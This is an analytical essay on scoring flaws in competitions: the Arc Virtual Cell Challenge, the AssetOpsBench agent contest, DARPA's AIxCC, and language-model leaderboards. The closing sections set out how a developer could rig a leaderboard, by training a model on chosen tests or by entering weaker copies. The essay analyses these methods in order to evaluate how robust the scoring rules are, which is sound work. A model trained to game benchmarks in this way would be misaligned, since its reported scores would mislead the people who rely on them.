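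gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, a participant's report from the last weeks of the contest, describes an uproar on its discussion forum. Entrants were multiplying their scores by transforming the data or increasing its variance, and some said that transformed random data had beaten the top models. The report gives no scores for these cases. It blames the floor, because the same transformations increased the MAE and would normally have cancelled their own gains. Some teams near the top of the public leaderboard were quite open about what they were doing, with names such as "Leaderboard Hacker".

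### The winners and the organisers' reply

Over 1,200 teams submitted results, and more than 300 made a final submission. Arc awarded $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000 to the top three:

| Place | Team | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BM_xTVC, from the company BioMap Research | a pretrained cell model combined with protein data and statistics from the training set |
| 2 | XLearning Lab, from Sichuan University | a fairly simple neural network working on averages over cells |
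| 3 | Outlier, from three universities | a statistical combination of measurements from other cell lines, enlarged to raise PDS |

All three had adapted their programs to the score. The winners trained their program to maximise PDS and DES directly, giving MAE only a small weight. They also gave the program a list of how often each gene had been affected in the training data, the same regularity that Chu's team exploited. XLearning Lab had calculated that PDS counted for about twice as much as DES. According to LaPierre, the winner's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's, and every other team in the top ten had an even higher one.

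Arc replied that knowing how the metrics worked was not enough, and that teams "still needed to capture real biological signals" to do well on DES and reach the top. The PDS results are good evidence that teams needed real signals. A program that makes the same prediction for every perturbation gets an average PDS of 0.51, even if it enlarges that prediction. Outlier's PDS on the public leaderboard was 0.83, which required real information about individual perturbations. The DES results are weaker evidence, because Chu's method got 0.32 without any such information, compared with Outlier's 0.38. By the formula above, PDS contributed about 22 of Outlier's total of about 32 public points. In a later comment, Chu agreed that the winning methods had relied on some biology but had ignored the size of the effects.

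### Simple models near the top

Some high-ranking programs were much simpler than the cell models the contest was meant to encourage. The biology company Turbine entered a regression model under the name Mean Predictors. Turbine reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) that the model led the public leaderboard for a time and finished 15th. The model ignored individual cells and used no pretrained network. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier describes a similarly simple entry, a small model that took minutes to train.

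LaPierre finished 38th with kernel ridge regression, after trying several neural networks that did worse. The method relies on other laboratories' published experiments. If two genes have similar effects when each is silenced in another cell line, they probably have similar effects in stem cells too. The program therefore predicts the unknown effect of silencing a gene from the known effects of the most closely related perturbations in the training data.

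The rankings suggest that most of the signal the score could detect was already in published data, in a form that regression could extract. They do not establish that simple models capture cell biology as well as large ones do. PDS and MAE use only the average over each perturbation's cells, so a network that also predicted the differences between cells gained nothing from doing so. A large network also had little to learn from, with only 150 training perturbations.

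### The Generalist Prize

Arc noticed during the contest that MAE no longer affected the leaderboard. It thought changing the rules midway would be unfair, so it added a separate Generalist Prize of $100,000. To choose the winner, it took the 50 final entries with the highest official scores, ranked them on seven metrics and averaged the ranks. The seven were the original three plus four measures of how well the predicted changes agreed with the real ones.

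A team from Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won with a generative model pretrained on about 7 million cells. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PRiMeFlow*, describe the model and compare its best version with three other leading entries on the private test data:

| Metric | Altos Labs | xBio | Mean Predictors | Shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 0.228 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.354 |
| PDS | 0.747 | 0.811 | 0.741 | 0.699 |
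| MAE (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.770 | 6.723 | 0.231 |
| Order of effect sizes | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.294 | 0.000 |
| Order of gene changes | 0.396 | 0.087 | 0.213 | 0.227 |
| Detecting affected genes (AUPRC) | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.582 | 0.576 |
| Correlation of changes | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.123 |
| Mean rank among these four | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.57 | 2.71 |

The new prize did reward more realistic predictions. Altos's MAE was about a ninth of xBio's, though still roughly three times the baseline value from the public data. But Altos's lead is narrow in this small comparison. Without MAE, xBio and Mean Predictors would have tied for first with a mean rank of 2.33, against 2.50 for Altos. The official ranks were among 50 entries, so those margins could have been different.

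Mean rank ignores how far apart the scores are, so a huge error on one metric had little effect on an entry's overall rank. Mean Predictors had an MAE about 250 times the baseline, yet Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that it finished third on the generalist leaderboard.

At least one of the added metrics, AUPRC, was itself flawed. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it measures how well a program finds affected genes without false alarms as it lowers its threshold for calling a gene affected. Turbine found that Arc's calculation inflated the scores of predictions based on averages over cells. Such predictions may provide only one point on the curve, and Arc's software extended the curve from that point as if a stricter threshold would have made the program more precise. Turbine's own entry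 benefited, with an AUPRC of 0.582 compared with 0.266 for Altos.

Altos also tuned its model to the official score. The model has a setting that exaggerates the features specific to each perturbation, and Yan and colleagues chose a high value because it improved PDS. In their tests on other data, high values usually made the simulated cells less realistic. Arc considered only teams in the top 50 on the official score for the Generalist Prize, so even a team that aimed only for that prize had a reason to tune its model this way.

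### The 2026 round

For the second contest, Arc made the task harder and replaced the three-part score with an aggregate of six metrics, which determined the final ranking. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the earlier score covered too few aspects of quality and encouraged teams to optimise for the metrics instead of the biology.

The task covered six cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. Arc provided no training set. Entrants received measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes, and had to predict the effects of silencing those genes. This task is closer to what biologists need, because many cells, such as rare types and some diseased tissue, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

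Arc announced the results in November 2026. A team from Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug-discovery company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. Illumina finished 0.105 points ahead of FlowState, while the teams in second to seventh place were within 0.02 points of each other.

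DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the top seven teams took existing measurements from other cell lines and adjusted them to fit the new cell lines. Its headline says that all seven used real experiments to find the answers, which could wrongly suggest that they silenced the genes in the test cells and copied down the results. The evidence for the seventh team, TAO, is thin, because it has disclosed little about its method beyond a social media post about using public data.

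The rules allowed this. Arc invited entrants to train on any data, including their own, and pointed out that public perturbation data were plentiful. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 appeared in public data from K562 cells, and 298 in data from two other cell lines. The final test set came out only two weeks before the deadline, which left entrants little time for new experiments.

The teams' data and methods differed considerably:

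| Place | Team | Main data | How it made predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | its own Billion Cell Atlas, covering more than 200 cell lines | statistical weighting of earlier experiments by their relevance |
| 2 | FlowState | 222 public data sets from 128 studies | separate modules for the direction and size of changes and for individual cells |
| 3 | Xaira | public and private data, over 37 million cells | a large pretrained model, corrected with earlier experiments |
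| 6 | AgingLab | public data from 32 types of cells or conditions | adapting earlier experiments to new cells |

The Obradovic Lab at Columbia University and C-team at the University of Copenhagen, which came fourth and fifth, also combined earlier experiments with machine learning.

### Prediction or access to data

A program that adapts old measurements to a new cell line makes a useful prediction if it gets the differences between the lines right. But the 2026 results suggest that the programs mostly transferred what the lines had in common. According to DeepTech's account of Arc's analysis, the top ten models on the public leaderboard predicted effects that were far too similar across cell lines. When the same gene was silent in two lines, the predicted effects had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current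 models did not yet add much to measurements from another cell line.

It is harder to establish whether Illumina won because of its data. Illumina (2026) credits the atlas in the headline of its announcement, and the size of its lead fits that explanation. But the team also used its own statistical method, and the contest had no way to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Private data did not guarantee success, since FlowState used only public data and finished ahead of Xaira. The simplest check would be to retrain Illumina's program on public data alone. If most of the lead disappeared, that would mean the score had mainly measured access to data.

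Which cell lines the data came from also matters. One of the three final lines, U-87 MG, came from a brain tumour. It was not entirely new to the field, because Altos's training data for the 2025 contest had included public measurements from these cells. DeepTech does not report whether Illumina's atlas covers any of the final lines. If it does, Illumina had an easier task than the other entrants, though still within the rules. The programs did worst on U-87 MG, where silencing a gene affected many more genes than in the other two lines, so there is no sign that the existing data revealed the answers.

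Organisers could address this with separate rankings for public and private data. They could also include a baseline that copies the effect measured in the most similar known cell line. An entry's margin over that baseline would show how much the program had added. A researcher looking for the best algorithm needs to know where the accuracy comes from, although someone who wants to buy the most accurate predictions may not care.

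### What the extra metrics changed

The six-metric score may have made it less worthwhile to exploit any one metric, but the leading programs still exaggerated how many genes would change. In 2025, the leaders had exaggerated the size of the changes. On the public cell lines, silencing a gene typically affected 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's program predicted about 500 and Xaira's predicted 122 to 136. The exaggeration may have been a side effect of their methods rather than a deliberate choice, but Illumina still won by a wide margin.

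Technical details still affected the order. Arc found that two submissions with the same average changes could differ by 0.004 points, depending on how the team turned the averages into individual cells, and only about 0.002 points separated third place from fourth. For the 638 teams with scores on both the public and final cell lines, the two scores agreed well overall, but the order changed considerably among the top 20. Xaira dropped from second to third, and FlowState rose from fifth to second. The contest therefore separated Illumina from the rest, but the order of the next six teams means little.

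In 2025, the missing penalty on one metric was a bigger problem than the number of metrics. LaPierre calculates that without the floor at zero, every team in the top 50 would have had a negative total. The baseline, which makes the same prediction for every perturbation, would have beaten them all with a score of 0. But simply removing the floor would have created a new problem, because MAE has no upper limit and would have dominated the ranking. Outlier's public total, for example, would have been about −5,100. Teams would have submitted different predictions under that rule, but many would probably have stayed close to the average.

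A maximum MAE would have worked better. A limit of four times the baseline, or 0.108, would have disqualified the top three teams on the public leaderboard, whose errors ranged from 0.605 to 4.218, but not Altos's model, which had an error of 0.092 on the same data. Teams could have competed on PDS and DES without having to beat an almost unbeatable baseline, but they could not have enlarged their predictions indefinitely. The limit would not have fixed DES, because Chu's last method had an MAE of 0.026 and would have passed. To block that method, Arc would have had to compare each team's predictions with real control cells instead of control cells supplied by the team.

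## Contests for AI agents: weights, units and hidden tests

The Virtual Cell score failed because bad predictions could earn high marks. In the 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, a contest for AI agents, the organisers made a simpler mistake by adding numbers in different units. Correcting it swaps first and second place, but so do several other reasonable changes to the scoring formula.

### Planning and carrying out maintenance

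Researchers at IBM and partner institutions ran the contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool large buildings. A task might be to list the faults that a chiller's temperature sensors can detect, or to work out which repairs could share one visit. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the four specialised agents that do the work. One fetches sensor data, one links faults to sensors, one makes forecasts and one handles work orders.

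The contest had two tracks. In the planning track, entrants changed how a language model divides a task into steps for the four agents. In the execution track, they changed how a program carries out a given plan, for instance what it does when an agent returns an error. The organisers kept everything else fixed, including the language model, so that differences in score would come from the part entrants could edit.

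Each track had 11 public tasks, which entrants could attempt repeatedly for a score, and 11 hidden tasks, which the organisers used once at the end. Entrants never saw the wording of any task. A language model judged whether each answer completed its task. Of 149 registered teams, only 11 got scores in both tracks and a place in the final ranking. ACM IKDD's *CODS 2025 Agentic AI Challenge* (2025), the official contest page, lists a prize of 50,000 rupees for the winner and 25,000 for each of two runners-up.

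The organisers combined the results in two steps:

track score = 0.6 × public + 0.3 × hidden + 0.1 × semantic match

final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution.

They gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and more relevant to real use.

### A term in the wrong units

The semantic match was supposed to carry 10 percent of the weight, but it ran from 0 to 1, while the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100. It never added more than 0.05 points to a track score, according to the organisers' own review, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*.

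The organisers could have found the mistake by putting an imaginary perfect entry through the formula. It would have scored 90.1 instead of 100.

The official winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, finished 0.227 points ahead of the team WaterLevel. WaterLevel had the better semantic match, but this reduced the winner's lead by only about 0.004 points. If the semantic-match term were multiplied by 100, it would reduce the lead by about 0.36 points, and WaterLevel would win by 0.126.

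Even in the right units, the semantic match would have had less influence than its 10 percent weight suggests. A term's effect on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by how much entries differ on it. Judging by the published scores, the top two teams had semantic matches between about 0.35 and 0.46, so the term could separate them by at most about one point per track, while a single public task was worth more than five points.

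The mistake may also have affected the third prize. LostSouls finished third with 51.864 points, and BlueCube fourth with 51.863. Their track scores imply that the two teams tied exactly on the tasks they solved. The organisers report that correcting the units would put BlueCube ahead, so BlueCube must have had the better semantic match. Even at a hundredth of its intended weight, the better match should have broken the tie in BlueCube's favour. LostSouls' official lead of 0.001 apparently came from rounding the percentages to two decimal places before adding them.

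### How one public task decided the contest

The scores behind the final ranking show how the winner got ahead:

| | Public planning | Hidden planning | Public execution | Hidden execution | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew (1st) | 71.43 | 45.45 | 72.73 | 45.45 | 57.002 |
| WaterLevel (2nd) | 72.73 | 54.55 | 63.64 | 54.55 | 56.775 |
| BlueCube (4th) | 72.73 | 54.55 | 45.45 | 63.64 | 51.863 |

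Each task was worth 9.09 percentage points (100/11) on its own set. After weighting, a public execution task added 3.27 points to the final score, a public planning task 2.18, a hidden execution task 1.64 and a hidden planning task 1.09.

Smart Maintenance Crew gained 3.27 points on WaterLevel by solving one more public execution task, but lost 2.73 by solving one fewer hidden task in each track. Its slightly lower public planning score reduced its total by another 0.31, leaving it about 0.23 points ahead. On hidden tasks alone, WaterLevel beat the winner in both tracks, and BlueCube beat the winner by more.

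The winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, had a public planning score of 71.43 percent. No number of successes out of 11 gives that score, since 8 of 11 is 72.73 percent and 7 of 11 is 63.64 percent. Five out of seven does, so perhaps some tasks failed to run or the judge did not score them. The organisers do not explain the figure. With 63.64 percent, Smart Maintenance Crew would have finished second.

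### Finding the break-even weight

A single calculation shows how much the choice of 0.4 and 0.6 mattered. Smart Maintenance Crew led in execution by 57.318 to 54.593, or 2.725 points. WaterLevel led in planning by 60.049 to 56.528, or 3.521 points. If execution has a weight of w and planning has 1 − w, the two teams tie when

2.725w = 3.521(1 − w),

which gives

w = 3.521 / (3.521 + 2.725) = 0.564.

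So the official winner leads only if execution counts for more than about 56 percent of the score. The organisers gave a sensible reason for choosing 60 percent, but they could have defended 50 percent just as easily, and then WaterLevel would have won. Correcting the units as well raises the break-even weight to about 62 percent.

The same method works for the balance between public and hidden tasks. The official formula gives hidden tasks a third of the total task weight, and WaterLevel would win if that share were more than about 35 percent.

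| Change to the formula | Lead of Smart Maintenance Crew | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | Smart Maintenance Crew |
| Remove the semantic match | 0.230 | Smart Maintenance Crew |
| Correct its units | −0.126 | WaterLevel |
| Give the two tracks equal weight | −0.398 | WaterLevel |
| Give public and hidden tasks equal weight | −1.87 | WaterLevel |

A break-even weight is easier to interpret than a test of a few alternative weights because readers can compare it with their own priorities. For example, a factory manager who thinks execution matters three times as much as planning can accept the official order of the top two, at least as far as that weight is concerned.

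### Eighty versions of the same score

The organisers also varied the weight of execution from 0 to 100 percent while multiplying the semantic match by factors from 1 to 100. The official winner stayed first in 44 percent of the 80 combinations. The average Kendall's tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61. The 11 teams form 55 pairs, so a typical alternative reversed the order of about 11 pairs.

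The 44 percent figure depends on which weights the organisers included in the sweep, so it is not the probability that the right team won. Some of those weights were extreme. Nobody would rank maintenance agents on planning alone, but that case counts as much as a 60-40 split. In the official units, Smart Maintenance Crew leads at weights from 56.4 percent to just under 100 percent, which is about 44 percent of the range. The figure therefore adds little to the break-even calculation, at least for first place.

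The organisers say the winner is stable only within a narrow band around the official settings. According to the published scores, the band is wide, but the official weight is close to one end. The winner would have been the same with execution weighted at 90 percent, but different if the official weight had been four percentage points lower. Testing only weights that somebody might propose, say 40 to 70 percent for execution, would have been more informative than testing the whole range.

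### Public scores against hidden scores

In the planning track, the 20 teams' public and hidden scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.69. Elsewhere in the review, the organisers give 0.62, apparently for the 11 ranked teams only. Among the 13 teams in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13. The public leader in that track fell from a public score of 72.73 to a hidden score of 45.45, while BlueCube and another team, Entropians, rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

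A sample of 13 teams and 11 tasks is too small to support the organisers' conclusion that public execution scores give no information about hidden performance. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible.

The swings also look less dramatic when counted in tasks. The leader solved three fewer hidden tasks than public ones, and the other two teams solved two more. If all entries had been equally good, solving each task at the average rate the organisers published, chance alone would typically have separated a team's public and hidden scores by about 15 points, and the expected correlation between the two scores would have been zero. So the result may mean that the public tasks tested the wrong thing, or that the 13 execution entries were too similar to rank reliably with 11 tasks. More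 tasks would settle the question, because with 110 of the same kind the typical chance difference would drop to about 5 points.

Some of the public tasks barely distinguished between entries. No entry solved either of two tasks, and a third was solved in only two of 243 runs, so the practical maximum was 8 of 11, or 72.73 percent. Four teams tied at that score in planning. An entry with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' sample program also reached it, which suggests that the public planning score mostly measured how well the sample program performed.

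Every entry failed the same four of the 11 hidden planning tasks, so no hidden score could exceed 7 of 11, or 63.64 percent. This ceiling affects how to interpret the average drop of 11.3 points from public to hidden planning scores, which could otherwise look like leaderboard overfitting. One of the four tasks asked which kinds of time-series analysis the system supports. Entries had solved the public version 79 percent of the time, but all 35 runs on the hidden version scored zero on every measure, including clarity. A team that could answer the public version therefore lost 9.09 points on this task alone. The organisers think the agents declined to act, though a fault in the task or its scoring could produce the same pattern.

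The lower maximum also affects the organisers' comparison of methods. They treat the fall from public to hidden score as a sign of overfitting, and they credit one planning entry with the smallest fall among the leaders, from 72.73 to 63.64. But those were the highest practical scores on the two sets, so the entry may not have overfitted at all.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored programs

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) produced a much clearer winner. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 for programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, ran their programs for about 143 hours in the final. DARPA (2025) planned three unscored practice rounds and one scored round.

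A program could earn points in four ways, which the scoring guide by AIxCC (2025) sets out:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 2 |
| Patch that repairs it | 6 |
| Correct verdict on an outside report of a flaw | 1 |
| Bundle that links findings about the same flaw | 7 |

Points for the first three fell steadily with time, to half at the deadline. A bundle that linked a proof to its patch earned a bonus of half their combined points, plus up to 3 more if the program also linked them to a matching report. A wrong link lost points. A program that immediately proved and patched a flaw and linked the two got 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, while one that did the same at the last moment got 6.

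The organisers then multiplied the points for each piece of software by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the program's submissions on it that were accurate.

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

The fourth power makes the penalty tiny for programs that are usually right. The penalty was meant to discourage guessing, but a lucky guess could still raise a program's score. Suppose a program has proved a flaw for 2 points and then submits ten patches, one of which works. Only 2 of its 11 submissions are accurate, so a multiplier of 0.55 reduces its 8 points to 4.4, which is still more than twice what it had before. If all ten patches fail, it keeps only 0.6 points. Guessing raises the score on average if the chance that one of the ten works is above about 36 percent.

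### Why the winner was so far ahead

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review the contest using its full database and all seven programs. Several of the reviewers belong to the winning side, Team Atlanta, and others come from two other finalists and the organisers. They give the points in each category after the accuracy penalty:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Final | Lost to penalty |
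|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

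No reasonable choice of weights would have changed the winner. Team Atlanta led in every category except verdicts, and verdicts would have had to count about 79 times as much for another team to overtake it. Speed did not decide the top places either. Team Atlanta had 31 successful patches and Trail of Bits had 19, but their average scores per successful patch were close, at 5.5 and 5.3 points out of 6.

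Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to system stability. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up early on but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The most likely cause is a project in the third phase that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug came second in proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Even the winner's program failed on every challenge from one project without reporting an error. Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that the contest had "demanded extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches".

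The timing of the failures is good evidence that stability mattered a great deal. But the reviewers could not measure how many points a team lost to each crash, because the teams recorded too little about what their programs were doing. The reviewers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a low score came from weak methods, a breakdown or a poor strategy.

To get around this, the reviewers tested standard tools on the contest's 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. One tool found 34 of them. Two others, given working proofs of the flaws, correctly patched 31 and 33. The reviewers conclude that a program applying such methods reliably could have finished in the top three. That is plausible, since Trail of Bits came second with 28 flaws found and 19 patched (Trail of Bits, 2025). However, the reviewers combined the best results of three runs, and a contest program would have had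 to find each flaw before using these tools to patch it.

The wide lead also doesn't show that Team Atlanta would win by as much again. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers released the projects in no deliberate order. If the project that needed so much disk space had come last, Trail of Bits and Theori might have kept scoring almost to the end. Bootstrapping the results by project would miss this because it treats each result as independent, whereas here one failure could wipe out all the later scores. Only a second full run, with the projects in a different order, could show how much the sequence affected the ranking.

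### How the penalty changed second place

Before the accuracy penalty, Theori had about 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. The penalty took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits, which moved Theori from second place to third. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) lists prizes of $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so the drop cost Theori $1.5 million.

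Theori would have stayed second if the penalty had been less than about 45 percent of its actual size. But there were good reasons to penalise the team, and a loss of 7 percent looks mild for the extra work Theori's rejected patches would have caused. About 20 of its 63 counted patches were accurate, compared with 19 of 24 for Trail of Bits. Some of the rejected patches may have been surplus ones for flaws Theori had already repaired, but the software's maintainers would still have had to sort through them.

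Second place also depended on the bundles, which mostly reward a proof and a patch a second time. Without points for bundles, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about 160.8 to 154.3, even after the penalty. Trail of Bits comes second only if bundles count for at least 42 percent of their official value. The teams designed their programs for the actual rules, so these calculations show how sensitive the result was to the scoring, not what would have happened under different rules.

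### The best method or the best-engineered entry

For maintainers who want to install a program and leave it running, reliability is part of what makes it good. Reliability also mattered in AlgoPerf, where the winner reached more targets than any other entry. According to the AIxCC scoring guide, the score should reflect a program's value to open-source maintainers and contributors. By that standard, Team Atlanta deserved its win, and it was fair that other teams lost points to crashes.

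The final ranking is of little use to a researcher looking for a better way to find flaws. It placed 42-b3yond-6ug sixth of seven, with a total of 105 points, even though its method of finding flaws earned almost as many proof points as the winner's.

Whether the best-engineered entry also has the best method depends on why entries failed. A bug in the code that submits patches can be fixed without changing how the program finds flaws, so a low score caused by such a bug is a poor measure of the method. Theori's inaccurate patches are a less clear case. They came in bursts on one or two pieces of software, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the program generated many patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. If a better filter would solve the problem, the method is sound, but if the program can find good patches only by producing many bad ones, the inaccuracy is part of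 the method and should count against it.

The score also ignored spending as long as a team stayed within its budget. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on computing and language models and earned 3.8 points per thousand dollars, while Theori spent $32,000 and earned 6.6. Theori might have looked less efficient if its program had kept running, since later points may have cost more.

AssetOpsBench allowed fewer new methods because it fixed the language model and the four agents. Most execution entries improved by catching errors, cleaning up answers and trying another agent when the first one failed. Such safeguards are useful in a factory, and the contest was a reasonable way to compare them. But it could not show whether a different agent design would have done better, because the rules did not allow one.

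Organisers can separate the quality of a program's method from its stability by running every program twice. In the first run, the program handles all the tasks in sequence and has to keep working after its own errors. In the second, it starts each task on a clean machine, so a crash in one task cannot affect the next result. A team that does much better in the second run probably has a good method and an engineering problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend two measures that need fewer resources: recording what the programs do in more detail and entering a baseline built by the organisers. A baseline in AIxCC would have tested directly whether standard methods and a stable system were enough for third place.

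## Language-model leaderboards: averaging over many tests

Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended after 143 hours with a winner, most comparisons of language models have no end date. The operators of a standing leaderboard run each new model through the same set of tests, known as benchmarks, and combine the results into one index. The tests might cover school subjects, programming, law and logic puzzles. The developer of the top-scoring model can then announce that it is the best in the world, until another model scores higher.

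A contest with an end date can keep its final test data secret until entries are final, but a standing leaderboard seldom has that protection. Many of its questions are public, so a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Outsiders can rarely check, because the leading companies don't publish their training data. The set of entrants also keeps changing, and operators have to replace tests once the best models answer nearly every question correctly.

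Averaging over many tests seems to help with some of these problems, since a model that has memorised one test must still do well on the others. How much it helps depends on how the scores are combined.

### Mean score or mean win rate

The simplest index is a model's mean score over all tests. The main alternative is the mean win rate. On each test, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the index is the average of these shares. Without ties, a model in place r among n models has a win rate of

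(n − r)/(n − 1),

so ranking models by mean win rate gives the same order as ranking them by mean rank. Win rates therefore ignore the size of the gaps between scores, and they also depend on who else has entered, as scores in AlgoPerf did.

In this example, models A and B have taken five tests when a third model, C, arrives:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean score | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
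|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 72 | 66 | 50 | 40 | 61.8 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80 | 71 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 69.2 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 53.0 | – | 20% |

When only A and B are compared, A wins three tests and B wins two. Adding C puts B ahead by seven wins to six, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed, because B beats C on all five tests and A beats C on only three. By mean score, B leads with or without C.

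The example also shows that small differences in scores can greatly change a win rate. If A had scored two points less on each of the first three tests, its win rate against B alone would have fallen from 60 percent to zero, and its mean score would have fallen by 1.2 points.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of leaderboards from Stanford University, has used both win rates and mean scores. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), HELM's developers began with win rates because their tests used different metrics on different scales, which makes a plain average hard to interpret. In 2025 they used the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and can change a lot when test scores change slightly.

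Those are good reasons, but under the mean, tests on which scores vary widely have more influence than their equal weights suggest. In the example, B's higher mean comes entirely from the last two tests. Someone who needs a model for the kind of work the first three cover would do slightly better with A.

### How many tests a developer would have to target

Gordienko and colleagues also compared the rules by how hard each one makes it to rig a leaderboard. They treated tests as voters and models as candidates. Training a model on a test's questions is like bribing a voter to move that candidate to the top of the ballot and leave the others in the same order. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train it on to put it in first place. They assumed that training on a test would raise the model's score on that test to 100 percent and leave its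 other scores unchanged.

Under the mean score, the cheapest plan is easy to find. Let Δ be the gap between the leader's mean and the model's own, and let m be the number of tests. The developer sorts the tests by how much room the model has to improve on each and targets the largest gains first, until

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ.

Suppose there are ten tests, and the leader averages 80 points while the developer's model averages 70. The developer has to gain 100 points in total to catch up. If the model's two worst scores are 45 and 50, perfect scores on those two tests would add 105 points and put it in first place.

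Suppose that on every test the leader has a win rate of 90 percent and the developer's model has a win rate of 50 percent. Each test on which the developer's model moves up to first place raises its average by 5 points and lowers the leader's by half a point, because the leader loses a comparison it used to win. The model would need to do this on eight of the ten tests to close the 40-point gap. Raising a very low score can add a lot to a model's mean score, but the gain in its win rate depends only on how many rivals it overtakes.

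The researchers also considered the median score and a pairwise majority rule, under which the winner has to match or beat every rival on at least half the tests. They applied all four rules to two real leaderboards. One was HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, for 22 models. The other was the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, for 4,507 models. For the model in the middle of the distribution, the developer would have to target:

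| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A model can match the leader's median by scoring above it on about half the tests, but matching the leader's win rate can require more than half.

These figures make win rates look much safer, but the model in the middle is not the one to worry about. Nobody would believe a sudden jump from 2,000th place to first. A developer whose model is already close to the top has more to gain and less to explain, and for such models the differences between the rules are smaller. The table below gives the share of models that could reach first place by targeting five tests or fewer:

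| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 5% | 0.49% |

On MMLU, 14 percent is three models and 5 percent is one, so that column is weak evidence for any rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could win with five tests under the mean, 22 under win rates and 15 under pairwise majority, so win rates still do better than the mean, and pairwise majority does better than both. Pairwise majority also compares each pair of models without regard to the others, so adding C in the earlier example could not have changed the order of A and B. However, it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That didn't happen at the top of either leaderboard, where one model beat every other.

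Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under win rates, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to target is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem exactly for every model on both leaderboards with ordinary software, and a developer could do the same.

The researchers acknowledge that assuming perfect scores after training makes rigging look easier than it is. Training on leaked questions may raise a model's score without making it perfect, and can make the model worse at other things. The study also leaves out the possibility of entering weaker copies of a model. In the five-test example, B's developer could have taken first place from A without improving B, by releasing a weaker version that scored like C.

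### Diverse tests or a stable order

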